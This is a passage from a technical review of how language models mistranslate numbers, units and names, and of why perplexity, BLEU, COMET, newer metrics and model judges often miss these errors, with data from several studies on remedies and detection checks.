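The averages for large units don't show how widely the models differed. In translation into English, BLOOMZ-7B-MT got 11.1% right and GLM-4-9B-Chat got 98.9%. Without BLOOMZ, the average would be 86.4% instead of 78.0%. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. GLM has only 9 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-70B did worse in this direction than the 8-billion-parameter version (82.7% against 87.3%).

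Tang and colleagues tried three remedies for errors with large units on three of the weaker models. The first put conversion rules in the prompt, such as "1 billion = 10亿". The second asked the model to work step by step, translating the numbers before the sentence. The third, post-editing, corrected the finished translation. For this, a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, listed each number in the source beside its counterpart in the translation. Ordinary software then converted both to digits and, if they differed, put the correct digits into the translation.

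| | BLOOMZ-7B-MT, into Chinese | into English | Mistral-7B, into Chinese | into English | Llama-3.1-8B, into Chinese | into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 60.7% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 57.8% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules in prompt | 64.1% | 46.3% | 48.9% | 60.1% | 76.8% | 89.7% |
| Step by step | 66.8% | 45.1% | 50.7% | 59.7% | 80.7% | 90.8% |
| Post-editing | 94.8% | 93.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 96.3% |

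The two kinds of prompt helped only a little, except with BLOOMZ's very low score for translation into English. On the sentence about the company, Llama-3.1-8B with the conversion rules corrected the assets to $350 billion but changed the revenue from $10 billion to $1 trillion, when the correct figure was $100 billion. Working step by step, it wrote that 100,000,000,000 dollars was "1 billion USD" but gave the correct 100 billion in its final translation.

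Post-editing worked much better because it left the arithmetic to software. The model only had to find matching numbers, which is easier, and the results were almost the same whichever model had produced the translation. The scoring also favored this method because the software wrote its corrections as plain digits, which the lists of acceptable answers included. Large numbers written this way, such as "$350000000000", might be hard to read.

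### Dates, times and numbers in German

In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) tried the same remedies on translation between English and German and got nearly the opposite result. The test sentences came from the European Parliament, the European Medicines Agency and news commentary, and contained dates, times or numbers with separators. The five models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so they could run on an ordinary computer.

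| Model | Direct translation | Rules in prompt | Step by step | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.9% | 78.9% | 42.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.9% | 74.3% | 47.6% | 49.6% |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 48.7% | 55.5% | 52.5% | 25.9% |
| SalamandraTA-2B | 29.0% | 31.1% | 34.1% | 4.4% |
| SalamandraTA-7B | 24.0% | 26.9% | 24.1% | 2.3% |
| Average | 50.3% | 53.3% | 40.2% | 26.9% |

Each item could earn one point for its value and one for following the conventions of the target language, so these scores are not rates of correct values. A score of 50% could mean that every value was right and every format wrong. Some answers lost both points only because of their format, since the scoring software could not read dates written out in words.

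The format still matters, since an English 123.456 left unchanged in a German text reads as a number a thousand times larger. But scores that depend on format can be misleading. On a math test described in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), some models seemed much weaker in French than in English. Accepting answers such as "2.000" for 2,000, together with other corrections, reduced one gap from 17.6 percentage points to 1.2.

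Some of Kaye's examples are clear substitution errors. One translation turned "14 Uhr" (2:00 pm) into "2:30 pm". In another, 17/02/2014 became "seventeenth February two thousand twenty four". As printed, the year is off by ten, though Kaye presents this as a correct value in the wrong format.

Putting rules in the prompt gave the best average result, but the gain over direct translation was small. With the basic prompts, the gain was not statistically significant at Kaye's threshold of 0.008 ($p = 0.011$). It was significant only when the prompts named the exact variety of each language, such as British English.

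Post-editing did so badly partly because Kaye built it differently. Tang and colleagues' software changed a number only if it found an error. Kaye's converted every value it was given and put the result back into the sentence, so it could also spoil a correct translation. It also had more correct translations to spoil, because the two Qwen models already scored 80% to 92% on numbers without help.

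Finding the values was another weak point. According to Kaye's description of the method, text-matching patterns find them, but the appendix contains a prompt that asks a language model to do it. The two Salamandra models often responded to that prompt with a garbled copy of its example sentence, about results due on a Tuesday in July at 2:30 pm. That explains their scores of 4.4% and 2.3%, but even without them, post-editing would average 42.7%, far below the 66.2% for direct translation.

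Dates were also harder to convert than numerals. 三千五百亿 always means 350 billion, but 3/7/1986 is in July for a British reader and in March for an American one, so automatic conversion involves guessing which was meant.

Finally, Kaye's scoring was stricter. Tang and colleagues accepted plain digits, but Kaye's format point required the right separators. After post-editing, the Qwen models scored between 48.6% and 54.5% on numbers in both directions. Scores this close to 50% could mean that nearly every number earned one of its two points, perhaps for a correct value in the wrong format, but this is a guess because Kaye doesn't report the two points separately. The results therefore don't contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that software converts large units more reliably than a small model does, but they show that post-editing can do harm if it finds the wrong values or rewrites correct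 ones.

### Larger and newer models

Both studies tested mostly small open models. Seven of the nine models Tang and colleagues tested, and all of Kaye's, had 9 billion parameters or fewer. No similar test of number translation appears to exist for the leading models of late 2026, so the error rates above might not apply to them.

Reddy and colleagues tested a simpler skill on larger models, asking them to convert 30 numbers in each of 20 writing systems into ordinary digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 92% right on average, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, and Llama-3.3-70B 77%. The models made no errors on most scripts. Chinese numerals were a surprising exception, with Claude scoring 100%, GPT-4o 80%, Gemini 37% and Llama 20%. Only exact matches counted as correct, so some failures may have been differences in format. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

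For *Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese speaker checked translations into English by ten open models and counted the errors by type, using three sets of sentences about China, Britain and the United States. Qwen3.5-2B made 11 errors with numbers or units, while the larger versions, with 9, 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters, made only one or two each. The errors involved the Chinese *jin* (a unit of weight), British pounds, and converting centuries and decades into years. The test was fairly easy because Chen and colleagues left out sentences made up mainly of numbers, but the results suggest that such errors are now rare in good open models.

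For the leading closed models, there are only general scores. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its own translation models, gives GPT-6.1 Sol 92.5 out of 100 on 5,000 real-world texts, Claude Opus 5.5 92.1 and Gemini 4 Argon 90.3, with no separate figure for numbers. A general score can't replace that figure. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a change to the prompt cut detected digit errors from 1,012 to 607, but the average quality score rose only from 96.0 to 96.1. The errors were mostly a matter of format, with Hindi digits appearing in code or equations.

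## Why fluency and quality scores miss the error

Researchers usually judge a model by a score averaged over thousands of outputs, and most such scores barely change when a wrong unit, number or name replaces the right one. Some scores are computed without the input. Others compare the output with a correct version but penalize a wrong country no more than a harmless synonym.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one figure for a text of $N$ words:

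$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 40 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely words. Natural text has low perplexity. The formula doesn't include the input, so perplexity doesn't measure whether the output matches it. If the output says "twenty seconds" where the original text said "twenty kilograms", its perplexity can still be low, because both phrases are good English.

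Sproat and Jaitly's two-part system shows what happens when a score of this kind helps to choose the output. For English, the system chose the right reading 99.3% of the time, although it was among the candidates 99.8% of the time. The share of errors in which the language model had no right option was therefore

$$\frac{1 - 0.998}{1 - 0.993} = \frac{0.002}{0.007} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 29\%$$

In the remaining cases, Sproat and Jaitly explain, most of the wrong candidates were possible readings of other tokens, so the language model was unlikely to score them low. The language model can even turn a correct output into a wrong one. Suppose the channel network gives "kilograms" a probability of 0.55 and "seconds" 0.45, and the language model gives "seconds" one and a half times the probability of "kilograms" in that sentence. The product of the two probabilities is then higher for "seconds",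 so the system outputs it even though the channel network ranked "kilograms" first. A better language model would predict English text more accurately, but its score still wouldn't depend on the "kg" in the input.

Perplexity can reflect the input if the probabilities come from the sequence-to-sequence model itself, but it averages over so many easy words that rare errors barely affect the score. Sproat and Jaitly trained their attention networks until perplexity on held-out data was 1.003 for English and 1.002 for Russian, so the correct word typically had a probability of about 0.997 or 0.998. The Russian network had slightly better perplexity but got 7 tokens in 1,000 wrong, compared with 3 for the English network.

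### Accuracy over all tokens

Accuracy compares each output with the correct one, but these errors barely lower it because the expressions that matter are rare. Measures made up 142 of the 92,416 English test tokens, so misreading all of them would lower accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. If the attention network had also misread every amount of money, fraction and time, its accuracy would have fallen from 99.7% to about 99.5%, still above the two-part system's 99.3%.

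Separate figures for each class, like those for the 2016 networks, remove this problem, but all errors within a class still count equally. In the class of measures, "three centimeter" and "three kilometers" both count as wrong readings of "3 cm", although only "three kilometers" misleads a listener.

### BLEU

A sentence has many good translations, so a program can't just check whether the output is identical to a human one. BLEU gives partial credit instead. It counts how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences also occur in the human translation, called the reference. If $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences that match, then

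$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times BP \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $BP$ is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference.

Take a 20-word translation that matches the reference except for one word in the middle. That word spoils one of the 20 single words, two of the 19 pairs, three of the 18 triples and four of the 17 longer sequences:

$$\left(\frac{19}{20} \times \frac{17}{19} \times \frac{15}{18} \times \frac{13}{17}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.86$$

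The translation scores 86 whether it has "big" in place of "large" or "Norway" in place of "Tunisia". A different last word affects only one word sequence of each length, which gives a score of 95, so a wrong country at the end of a sentence lowers the score less than a synonym in the middle.

Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before applying the BLEU formula. If the test set has 100 sentences of 20 words each, and the only mismatch is a wrong country in the middle of one sentence, BLEU falls from 100 to about 99.9. Sproat and Jaitly wrote that an occasional error like reading pounds as euros would hardly affect a translation system's BLEU score.

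A related metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters instead of words. It also doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, and a year with one wrong digit still matches in most of its characters.

### COMET and wrong numbers

COMET was meant to judge meaning better than metrics that count matching words, such as BLEU. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a multilingual language model further trained on human ratings of translations. It takes the source, the translation and usually a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. Its scores agree with human judgments much better than BLEU's do, partly because it can recognize a good paraphrase. But it has to learn from the ratings which differences matter.

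The metric has learned to reward fluency. Zouhar and colleagues tested it on German sentences unrelated to the English source, then on the same sentences with their words shuffled. The unrelated sentences scored 0.373 and the shuffled ones 0.244, compared with an average of 0.837 for a real translation system. For Chinese into English, there was almost no gap between the unrelated and shuffled sentences.

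The best-known evidence on numbers and names comes from Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They let the metric choose the translations and then looked at what it had chosen. A translation model between German and English produced 100 random candidates for each sentence. The program then compared every candidate $h$ with all the others, using the metric $u$ as a measure of similarity, and kept the one with the highest average:

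$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{h' \in C} u(x, h, h')$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence and $C$ is the set of candidates. If most candidates contain the right number, a metric that is sensitive to wrong numbers should reject the few that don't.

COMET often failed to do so. In one sentence, a musician named Green left a band in 1970. The candidate chosen with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, kept the year, but the one chosen with COMET had 1980. Amrhein and Sennrich checked the apparent number errors by hand to remove false alarms such as "15:00" for "3 pm". These are the shares of numbers that were really wrong, for both directions together:

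| Metric used to choose | Wrong numbers |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

Ordinary beam search, which uses no metric, kept more numbers correct than any of these. COMET's weakness therefore does the most harm when developers use COMET to select translations or train a system, because doing so favors translations with errors that COMET fails to detect.

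An official comparison of metrics in 2021 had seemed to show the opposite. When two translations differed only in a swapped number, COMET mostly preferred the correct one. Amrhein and Sennrich point out that real candidates differ in many ways at once, so what counts is how heavily the metric penalizes a wrong number compared with other differences. To measure this, they made one change at a time to a good translation and recorded how far its average similarity to the 100 candidates fell. These are the results for German into English with the 2020 version:

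| Change | In a number | In a name | In an ordinary noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a digit or letter | 0.047 | 0.054 | 0.255 |
| Delete a digit or letter | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.214 |
| Replace a digit or letter | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.270 |
| Replace the whole item | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.320 |

Replacing a digit, which creates a typical substitution error, lowered the score the least. The candidates were often poor translations, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with two human translations for comparison. The drops were larger, but changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number.

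The comparison is not quite even, because changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, whereas changing a digit produces another valid number. Replacing the whole noun with a random one may also make the sentence look odd. COMET may therefore be detecting faults that are visible in the translation, which substitution errors don't have.

Another of their figures helps explain how the translation with 1980 could score higher. When they replaced one human translation with another, the score rose or fell by 0.111 on average, so a small score difference due to wording can easily outweigh the penalty for a wrong digit.

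Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET, adding about 61,000 translations with altered numbers and names to about 640,000 ordinary examples. They lowered the human ratings of the altered translations by a fixed penalty. With the largest penalty, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of change in numbers and names than to the same changes in nouns, but this was not true of replacing a digit. Translations chosen with the retrained metric had more correct numbers than before, but on average still fewer than those chosen with BLEU or chrF++.

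The retrained versions agreed with human judgments almost exactly as well as the original, with correlations within 0.006 on average. This means that agreement with human ratings, the usual test of a metric, barely measures whether the metric detects wrong numbers.

### Adding word overlap to COMET

Since word-overlap metrics react to any changed number or name, *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) tries to combine them with COMET. The simplest version is a weighted average of BLEU, chrF and COMET scores. Another feeds the BLEU and chrF scores into COMET during training, so that it can learn when to rely on them. The most detailed version aligns the translation with the reference, labels each piece of a word "OK" or "BAD" depending on whether it matches, and gives COMET these labels along with the text.

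They tested the versions on DEMETR, a challenge set of 31,000 examples built to reveal where metrics fail. Each example pairs a machine translation with a copy that contains one added mistake, and the metric should score the copy lower. The table shows how often each metric did so.

| Metric | Critical errors | Minor errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 79.3% | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| chrF | 90.8% | 80.8% | 87.2% |
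| COMET | 95.8% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| COMET, retrained with artificial errors | 95.5% | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| Weighted average | 96.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| COMET with BLEU and chrF scores | 97.0% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| COMET with word labels | 96.5% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

Glushkova and colleagues score a metric by its correct choices minus its wrong ones, as a share of the total. The word labels gave the best overall result, raising COMET's score from 0.875 to 0.924, but most of the gain was on minor errors. On critical errors, the labels added 0.7 percentage points, less than the 1.2 added by the BLEU and chrF scores. Training with artificial errors brought no gain, even though Glushkova and colleagues aimed them at numbers and names, the weaknesses found in 2022.

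BLEU and chrF did worse than plain COMET even on critical errors, which they are thought to catch well. This is probably because the copies alter a machine translation, whose wording often differs from the reference. If the added mistake changes a word that already didn't match the reference, the overlap stays the same.

Any method based on overlap also needs a reference. A company translating new documents has no references for them, so these combined metrics can help it choose a system but can't catch a wrong number in a new translation.

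### Newer metrics and model judges

The most widely tested successors to COMET are xCOMET and MetricX, which are also trained on human ratings and have versions that work without a reference. Researchers now also use general language models to grade translations.

Newer metrics do well on average at detecting clear changes of meaning. *AskQE* (2025) reports scores from their reference-free versions for translations into several languages, each with one deliberate change. For English into French, xCOMET averaged 0.845 when the change was a synonym and 0.573 when it critically altered the meaning. MetricX, where lower is better, averaged 3.7 and 6.7. BLEU can't make this distinction. However, the changes weren't limited to numbers and names, and an average can hide many individual misses.

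Smaller changes are harder for metrics to detect. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) built 1,031 pairs of translations that differ by a single error. In some pairs the error is a wrong word, as when a crow becomes a pigeon, and in others it is a wrong title, as when the duke of Zhao becomes a king. They also made 334 pairs with harmless differences. The table gives the average drop in score for some of these changes. Zero is a metric's average drop over all the changes tested, so a negative value means a smaller drop than average, or none. GEMBA scores are ratings given by a GPT model.

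| Metric | Wrong word | Wrong title | Chinese name added in brackets | Different sentence breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| COMET | −0.17 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.67 |
| xCOMET | +0.28 | −0.21 | −0.63 | −0.40 |
| MetricX-24 | +0.28 | −0.05 | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| GEMBA | +0.87 | −0.19 | −0.73 | −0.74 |

Quinjica and colleagues conclude that no metric reliably detects wrong titles. This is fair to COMET, which penalized a false title of king about as much as a helpful note in brackets, but it seems too harsh on the newer metrics. Scores are measured relative to an average that includes drastic changes, such as leaving the whole text in Chinese, and the last three metrics all penalized a wrong title more than either harmless change. Those three also clearly penalized wrong words, which COMET and chrF did not, though they penalized wrong titles much less than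 wrong words.

The most recent test on names is hard to interpret. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) kept the translation unchanged and used GPT-5.5 to replace names in the reference with other names of the same kind. A correct translation should score lower after this change because it no longer matches the reference, but the score rose in 27% of segments for xCOMET and 23% for MetricX. Among the third of segments with the fewest names, it rose in 38% and 30%, respectively.

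The chrF scores cast doubt on these numbers because they rose in 98% of segments, by 43 points on average. Replacing a name that the translation shares with the reference should reduce the overlap, and no name is long enough to add 43 points. The altered references were probably closer to the translations in other ways, which would also have raised the xCOMET and MetricX scores. Even without this problem, the test would measure how a faulty reference affects the metrics' scores, not how well the metrics detect a wrong name in a translation.

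*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models were best at judging which translation system is better overall. On individual segments, simpler reference-based metrics, including chrF, outranked them, which surprised the organizers. A substitution error affects one segment, so a judge that ranks whole systems well may still miss it. That year's challenge sets also showed that metrics still scored fluent text with the wrong content too highly.

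Language models detect planted translation errors much more easily than other errors. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) asked language models whether German translations of English sentences contained a serious error. They scored the answers with a correlation that is 1 for perfect judgment and 0 for guessing. On a recent dataset made largely by altering correct translations, GPT-4o scored 0.95 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.96. On a 2021 benchmark with subtler changes in meaning, they scored 0.33 and 0.34, and the best result was 0.51, from a smaller GPT model with extra training on the task. Stronger models have since appeared, but the gap is a reason not to treat a high score on artificial errors as evidence that a model can detect real ones.

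Mistranslated technical terms are similarly hard to detect. A model judge described in *TermJudge* (2026) found 61% of the errors that people had marked, and 37% of the terms it flagged were false alarms.

The 2022 results therefore no longer describe the best metrics, at least for wrong words. It is less clear whether they still hold for numbers and units, because none of these newer tests reports those errors separately.

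### Correct numbers marked as errors

Scoring programs also penalize correct numbers that are written differently from the reference. Speech recognition is especially prone to this, because one system may write "12:25" where another writes "twelve twenty-five". Researchers therefore usually convert both transcripts to a standard form before computing the word error rate.

*The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) shows how badly this can go with the widely used program released with Whisper. The program turns the reference "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" and the correct transcript "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25". That counts as two errors in three words, or about 67%. The false transcript "It's 12:35" would also score 67%, so here the measure can't distinguish the right time from a wrong one. For languages other than English, the program doesn't convert numbers at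 all.

Kacprzak and Fraś compared pairs of transcripts of the same parliamentary recordings, one with numbers in digits and the other with numbers in words. Both versions were correct, but they differed by about 1% in English and 2.2% in a Polish collection full of dates and amounts. After suitable conversion, the difference fell to 0.3% in English and zero in the Polish collection.

Differences of this size can change which system appears better. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper on recordings from the European Parliament, with and without a prompt that led it to write numbers as words. They scored both outputs against transcripts with numbers written as words.

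| Word error rate | Whisper | Whisper, prompted to use words |
|---|---|---|
| English, numbers left as they are | 8.46% | 8.38% |
| English, numbers converted | 7.87% | 8.36% |
| Polish, numbers left as they are | 7.85% | 7.52% |
| Polish, numbers converted | 6.97% | 7.23% |

Prompting seemed to help in both languages, but with the numbers converted it turned out to have made the transcripts slightly worse.

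The distortion can be far larger when numbers are the whole answer. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), language models answered 1,000 questions in scientific notation. A strict scoring program marked only 0.5% of Mistral Small 4's answers correct, because it couldn't parse forms such as "1.494 x 10^4 liters". After the researchers rewrote the answers in a form it could parse, it marked 99.6% correct. Across the five systems tested, scores ranged from 0.5% to 34.7% before the rewriting and from 88.6% to 99.6% after it.

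Some failures were errors in the number itself, not its format. In a separate set of unit conversions, 301 answers were still wrong after correction, and 265 of these were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. A scoring program therefore has to accept "1.494 x 10^4" for 14,940 but reject 1,494.

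## Checks that compare the output with the input

A new document has no reference translation, but a check can still catch substitution errors by comparing the output with the input. For example, if the input contains "3 cm" and the output has "three kilometers" in its place, the output is wrong. This works only if the check can distinguish differences in meaning from harmless differences in form.

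### Matching numbers, units and names

The simplest check extracts the numbers and units from the input and the output and flags the sentence if they differ. Oksanen (2026) tested such a rule in *INVAR-Agri* by planting errors in the published translations of two English operator manuals for farm machinery. The errors included a service interval of 300 hours instead of 30 and a tightening torque of 85 N instead of 85 Nm. The rule caught all 1,477 wrong numbers and units, in 24 languages, and flagged only 0.8% of a sample of unaltered passages.

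The rule did much worse on harmless changes in notation, such as "N·m" for "Nm", flagging 38% of the 432 that Oksanen made. Better handling of separators and symbols would prevent most of these false alarms. Unit conversions are harder, because the rule must treat 8.5 daNm and 85 Nm as the same torque.

When Amrhein and Sennrich matched numbers in their test of COMET, about 3% of all the numbers were wrongly flagged as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm" or "fifteen" for "15". In German-to-English translation, a human translation matched the source's numbers less well than the model's ordinary output did (93.2% against 95.9%), probably because people rephrase more freely.

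A programmer can add rules for such cases, but a loose rule may hide real errors. If the program accepts "3:00" for "15:00" because some countries use a 12-hour clock, it will also accept a translation that moves an afternoon appointment to the middle of the night. A program that compares which numbers occur but not where also misses the error when a price "rose from 30 to 50" in the source and "rose from 50 to 30" in the translation.

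Names are harder to match because their spelling can change between languages, and the program has to find them first. Amrhein and Sennrich compared people's names in two human translations of the same text. The names matched only 74% of the time in English and 78% in German, so a simple name check would raise many false alarms.

### Translating the output back

Someone who reads only English can check a Finnish translation by having a program translate it back and comparing the result with the original. In text normalization, the equivalent is to turn "three kilometers" back into "3 km" and compare that with the original input, "3 cm". The check misses the error if the back-translation repairs it, which can easily happen because the back-translator is also biased toward likely text.

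Oksanen measured this with EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open language model, before and after training it on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer. A program looked for each planted error in the back-translation:

| Planted error | Still visible, before training | Still visible, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 97% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 88% |
| Opposite word, such as "on" for "off" | 70% | 60% |
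| Missing negation | 85% | 66% |
| "Should" for "must" | 94% | 30% |

One Estonian translation said that used oil "should" be collected, but the trained model translated this back into English as "must", the word in the original, which hid the error. The model had learned from training what manuals usually contain. Training also raised the average COMET score of the back-translations from 80.0 to 84.9, so the model appeared to improve while hiding more errors. Most wrong numbers remained visible in the back-translations, presumably because the surrounding words rarely indicate the correct number.

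Back-translation also raises many false alarms, because the second translation adds its own errors and rewordings. Oksanen's program found differences in 24% of unaltered passages before training and 17% after. The method did poorly as a measure of general quality in a 2022 competition (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022, *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*). One team's back-translation scores for English–Czech translations had a correlation of 0.285 with human ratings, compared with 0.560 for the organizers' baseline.

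Back-translation can help people who have no other way to check a translation. Oksanen cites a study in which physicians noticed a critical error in a medication instruction more often with back-translation than with an automatic quality score. In another study that Oksanen cites, with 52 users, back-translation made people more confident in their translations but did not improve the translations.

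### Confidence and repeated samples

A model gives a probability to every word it writes, so a low probability could warn of an error. In the first invented example of "3 cm", the model wrote "kilometers" with a probability of 0.62, and a rule that flags any unit below 0.9 would catch the error. But if the score for "kilometers" had been 7 instead of 4.5, its probability would have been 0.95, and the rule would have missed it. The softmax computes each word's probability only from how its score compares with the others, so a strong expectation that raises the wrong word's score also raises its probability.

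Correct words can have low probabilities too. If "big" and "large" fit equally well, each may get about 0.5. An average over the whole sentence mixes such harmless choices with the substitution error, so it makes more sense to look only at the probabilities of numbers, units and names.

Another check has the model produce several outputs, picking each word at random according to its probabilities, and flags any item on which the outputs disagree. If a unit has probability $q$ each time, the chance that at least one of five outputs has something else is

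$$1 - q^5$$

If the model gives the wrong unit a probability of 0.62, the check has a 91% chance of flagging it. If the probability is 0.95, the chance is only 23%. The check would also flag a correct unit just as often at that probability, because it has no information beyond the model's own probabilities.

Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment gives some support for sampling. In several cases where COMET chose a translation with a wrong number or name, most of the 100 candidates had the right one, so comparing the candidates would have revealed the error. But these errors came from random sampling, and an error in the model's most probable translation may well recur in most of the samples.

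Researchers tend to combine confidence with other evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) added measures of a translation's uncertainty to a detector that also used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. According to Zerva and colleagues, general quality estimators with such measures did less well in 2022 than those that relied more on extra pre-training.

### Trained estimators and language-model judges

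A quality estimator is a metric like COMET that needs no reference. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) reports that the best quality estimators now perform as well as metrics that use a reference. That comparison is of overall quality, so it doesn't show whether quality estimators detect wrong numbers.

General language models can do the same job and also point to the error. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the model is given the source and the translation and prompted to list errors as major or minor, with major errors including those that could mislead the reader by changing the meaning. A reviewer can then check a particular word instead of rereading the whole sentence. But the language model may share the translation model's biases, in which case it can miss the same error.

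### Critical error detection at WMT

In 2021, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) introduced a task in which a system receives a source sentence and its translation and decides whether the translation contains a critical error. A critical error is one that could mislead people about matters such as health, safety, law or money. From the start, the error types included wrong names and wrong numbers, dates or units, as well as toxic language, safety risks and reversed meanings.

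The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient. It uses the numbers of errors caught ($TP$), errors missed ($FN$), false alarms ($FP$) and correct sentences left alone ($TN$):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Chopra and colleagues used a correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Oksanen reports that the best English–German system in 2021 scored only 0.55 on this measure.

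For 2022, the organizers created new data by using a program to plant errors in translated news articles. In an example from the WMT task page, women's share of seats on European boards became their share on "US corporate boards". In another, 5% of the world's population became 0.7%. Each test set had 500 sentences, about 5% of which contained an error. The organizers provided similar planted errors for training but encouraged teams not to use them, and ranked teams that did separately from those that didn't.

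| System | Trained on planted errors | English–German | Portuguese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU X Upstage | Yes | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| Organizers' baseline | Yes | 0.855 | 0.934 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.564 | 0.721 |
| Organizers' baseline | No | 0.074 | −0.001 |

The organizers counted as many sentences as flagged as there were errors in the test. The score then depends only on the share of errors found, $r$, and the share of sentences with errors, $p$:

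$$\text{MCC} = \frac{r - p}{1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.05$, CometKiwi found about 59% of the errors in German and 73% in English, and the same percentages of its alarms were correct. *CometKiwi* (2022) describes the system as a general quality estimator, not trained specifically for the task. The untrained baseline, a version of COMET that works without a reference, was also a general estimator, but it did no better than chance on Portuguese–English. Each test set had only about 25 errors, so one more or one fewer could noticeably change a system's score.

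Zerva and colleagues attribute the high scores to patterns in the planted errors, which a model can learn from enough examples. They consider the results without such training more realistic, because real critical errors are rare and there is little labeled data.

Chopra and colleagues tested newer models on the 2021 and 2022 development sets, so their scores are not directly comparable with the official ones. On the 2022 data, which had 951 errors in 17,280 sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.55 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.62 when they were only prompted for a verdict. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92 after training that included planted errors. XLM-R-large, a much older and smaller model, scored 0.87 on the 2022 data and 0.46 on the 2021 data. It beat every language model that was only prompted, even when the verdict was decided by a vote among three answers from the same model. The leading models of late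 2026 are much stronger than these, but there appear to be no published results for them on this task.

### A trained checker on real translations

Oksanen also trained EuroLLM to compare an English passage with its translation and either answer "Same meaning" or describe the difference. The training data had 17,295 examples, about half of them with a planted error. The trained model caught 93% to 98% of wording errors, such as missing negations, but only 85% of wrong numbers and 62% of wrong units.

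The errors that the trained checker missed show how much it depended on its training examples, in which numbers were doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5. Across three training runs, it caught 86% to 95% of numbers that were ten times too large, but only 4% to 55% of those that were ten times too small. It never caught "Nm" changed to "N". With the simple matching rule added, it caught these errors too, but the combination flagged 39% of the harmless changes in notation.

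The checker also raised false alarms on real translations. It flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages, but Oksanen read them and found that only one differed in meaning from the English. In ten of the others, the checker had misread *tulee*, a normal Finnish way to express an obligation, as "should". In the remaining nine, it reported a missing negation where the Finnish expressed the same meaning in another way.

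### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if errors are rare enough. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 contains a substitution error, and a detector catches 95% of errors but also flags 1% of correct sentences. In 10,000 sentences, it will raise about 100 false alarms and catch 0.95 errors on average, or about 105 false alarms for each error caught. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of sentences with an error, $s$ the share of errors caught and $f$ the share of correct sentences flagged, then the share of alarms that are real is

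$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Most tests hide this problem because they contain far more errors than ordinary text does. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on the artificial dataset, where half the translations had errors. A detector that catches 97.5% of errors and flags 2.5% of correct sentences would get that score. The same detector would score 0.81 if only 5.5% of the sentences had errors, as in the 2022 data. GPT-4o scored 0.55 on that data, so rarer errors explain only part of the drop. The rest probably comes from errors that are harder to recognize.

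Checking only sentences with numbers, units or names raises the share of alarms that are real. If one sentence in ten has such an item and all the errors are in those sentences, the error rate among them is one in 1,000. With the same detector, about 9% of alarms are then real. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because differences in notation also cause false alarms in these sentences.

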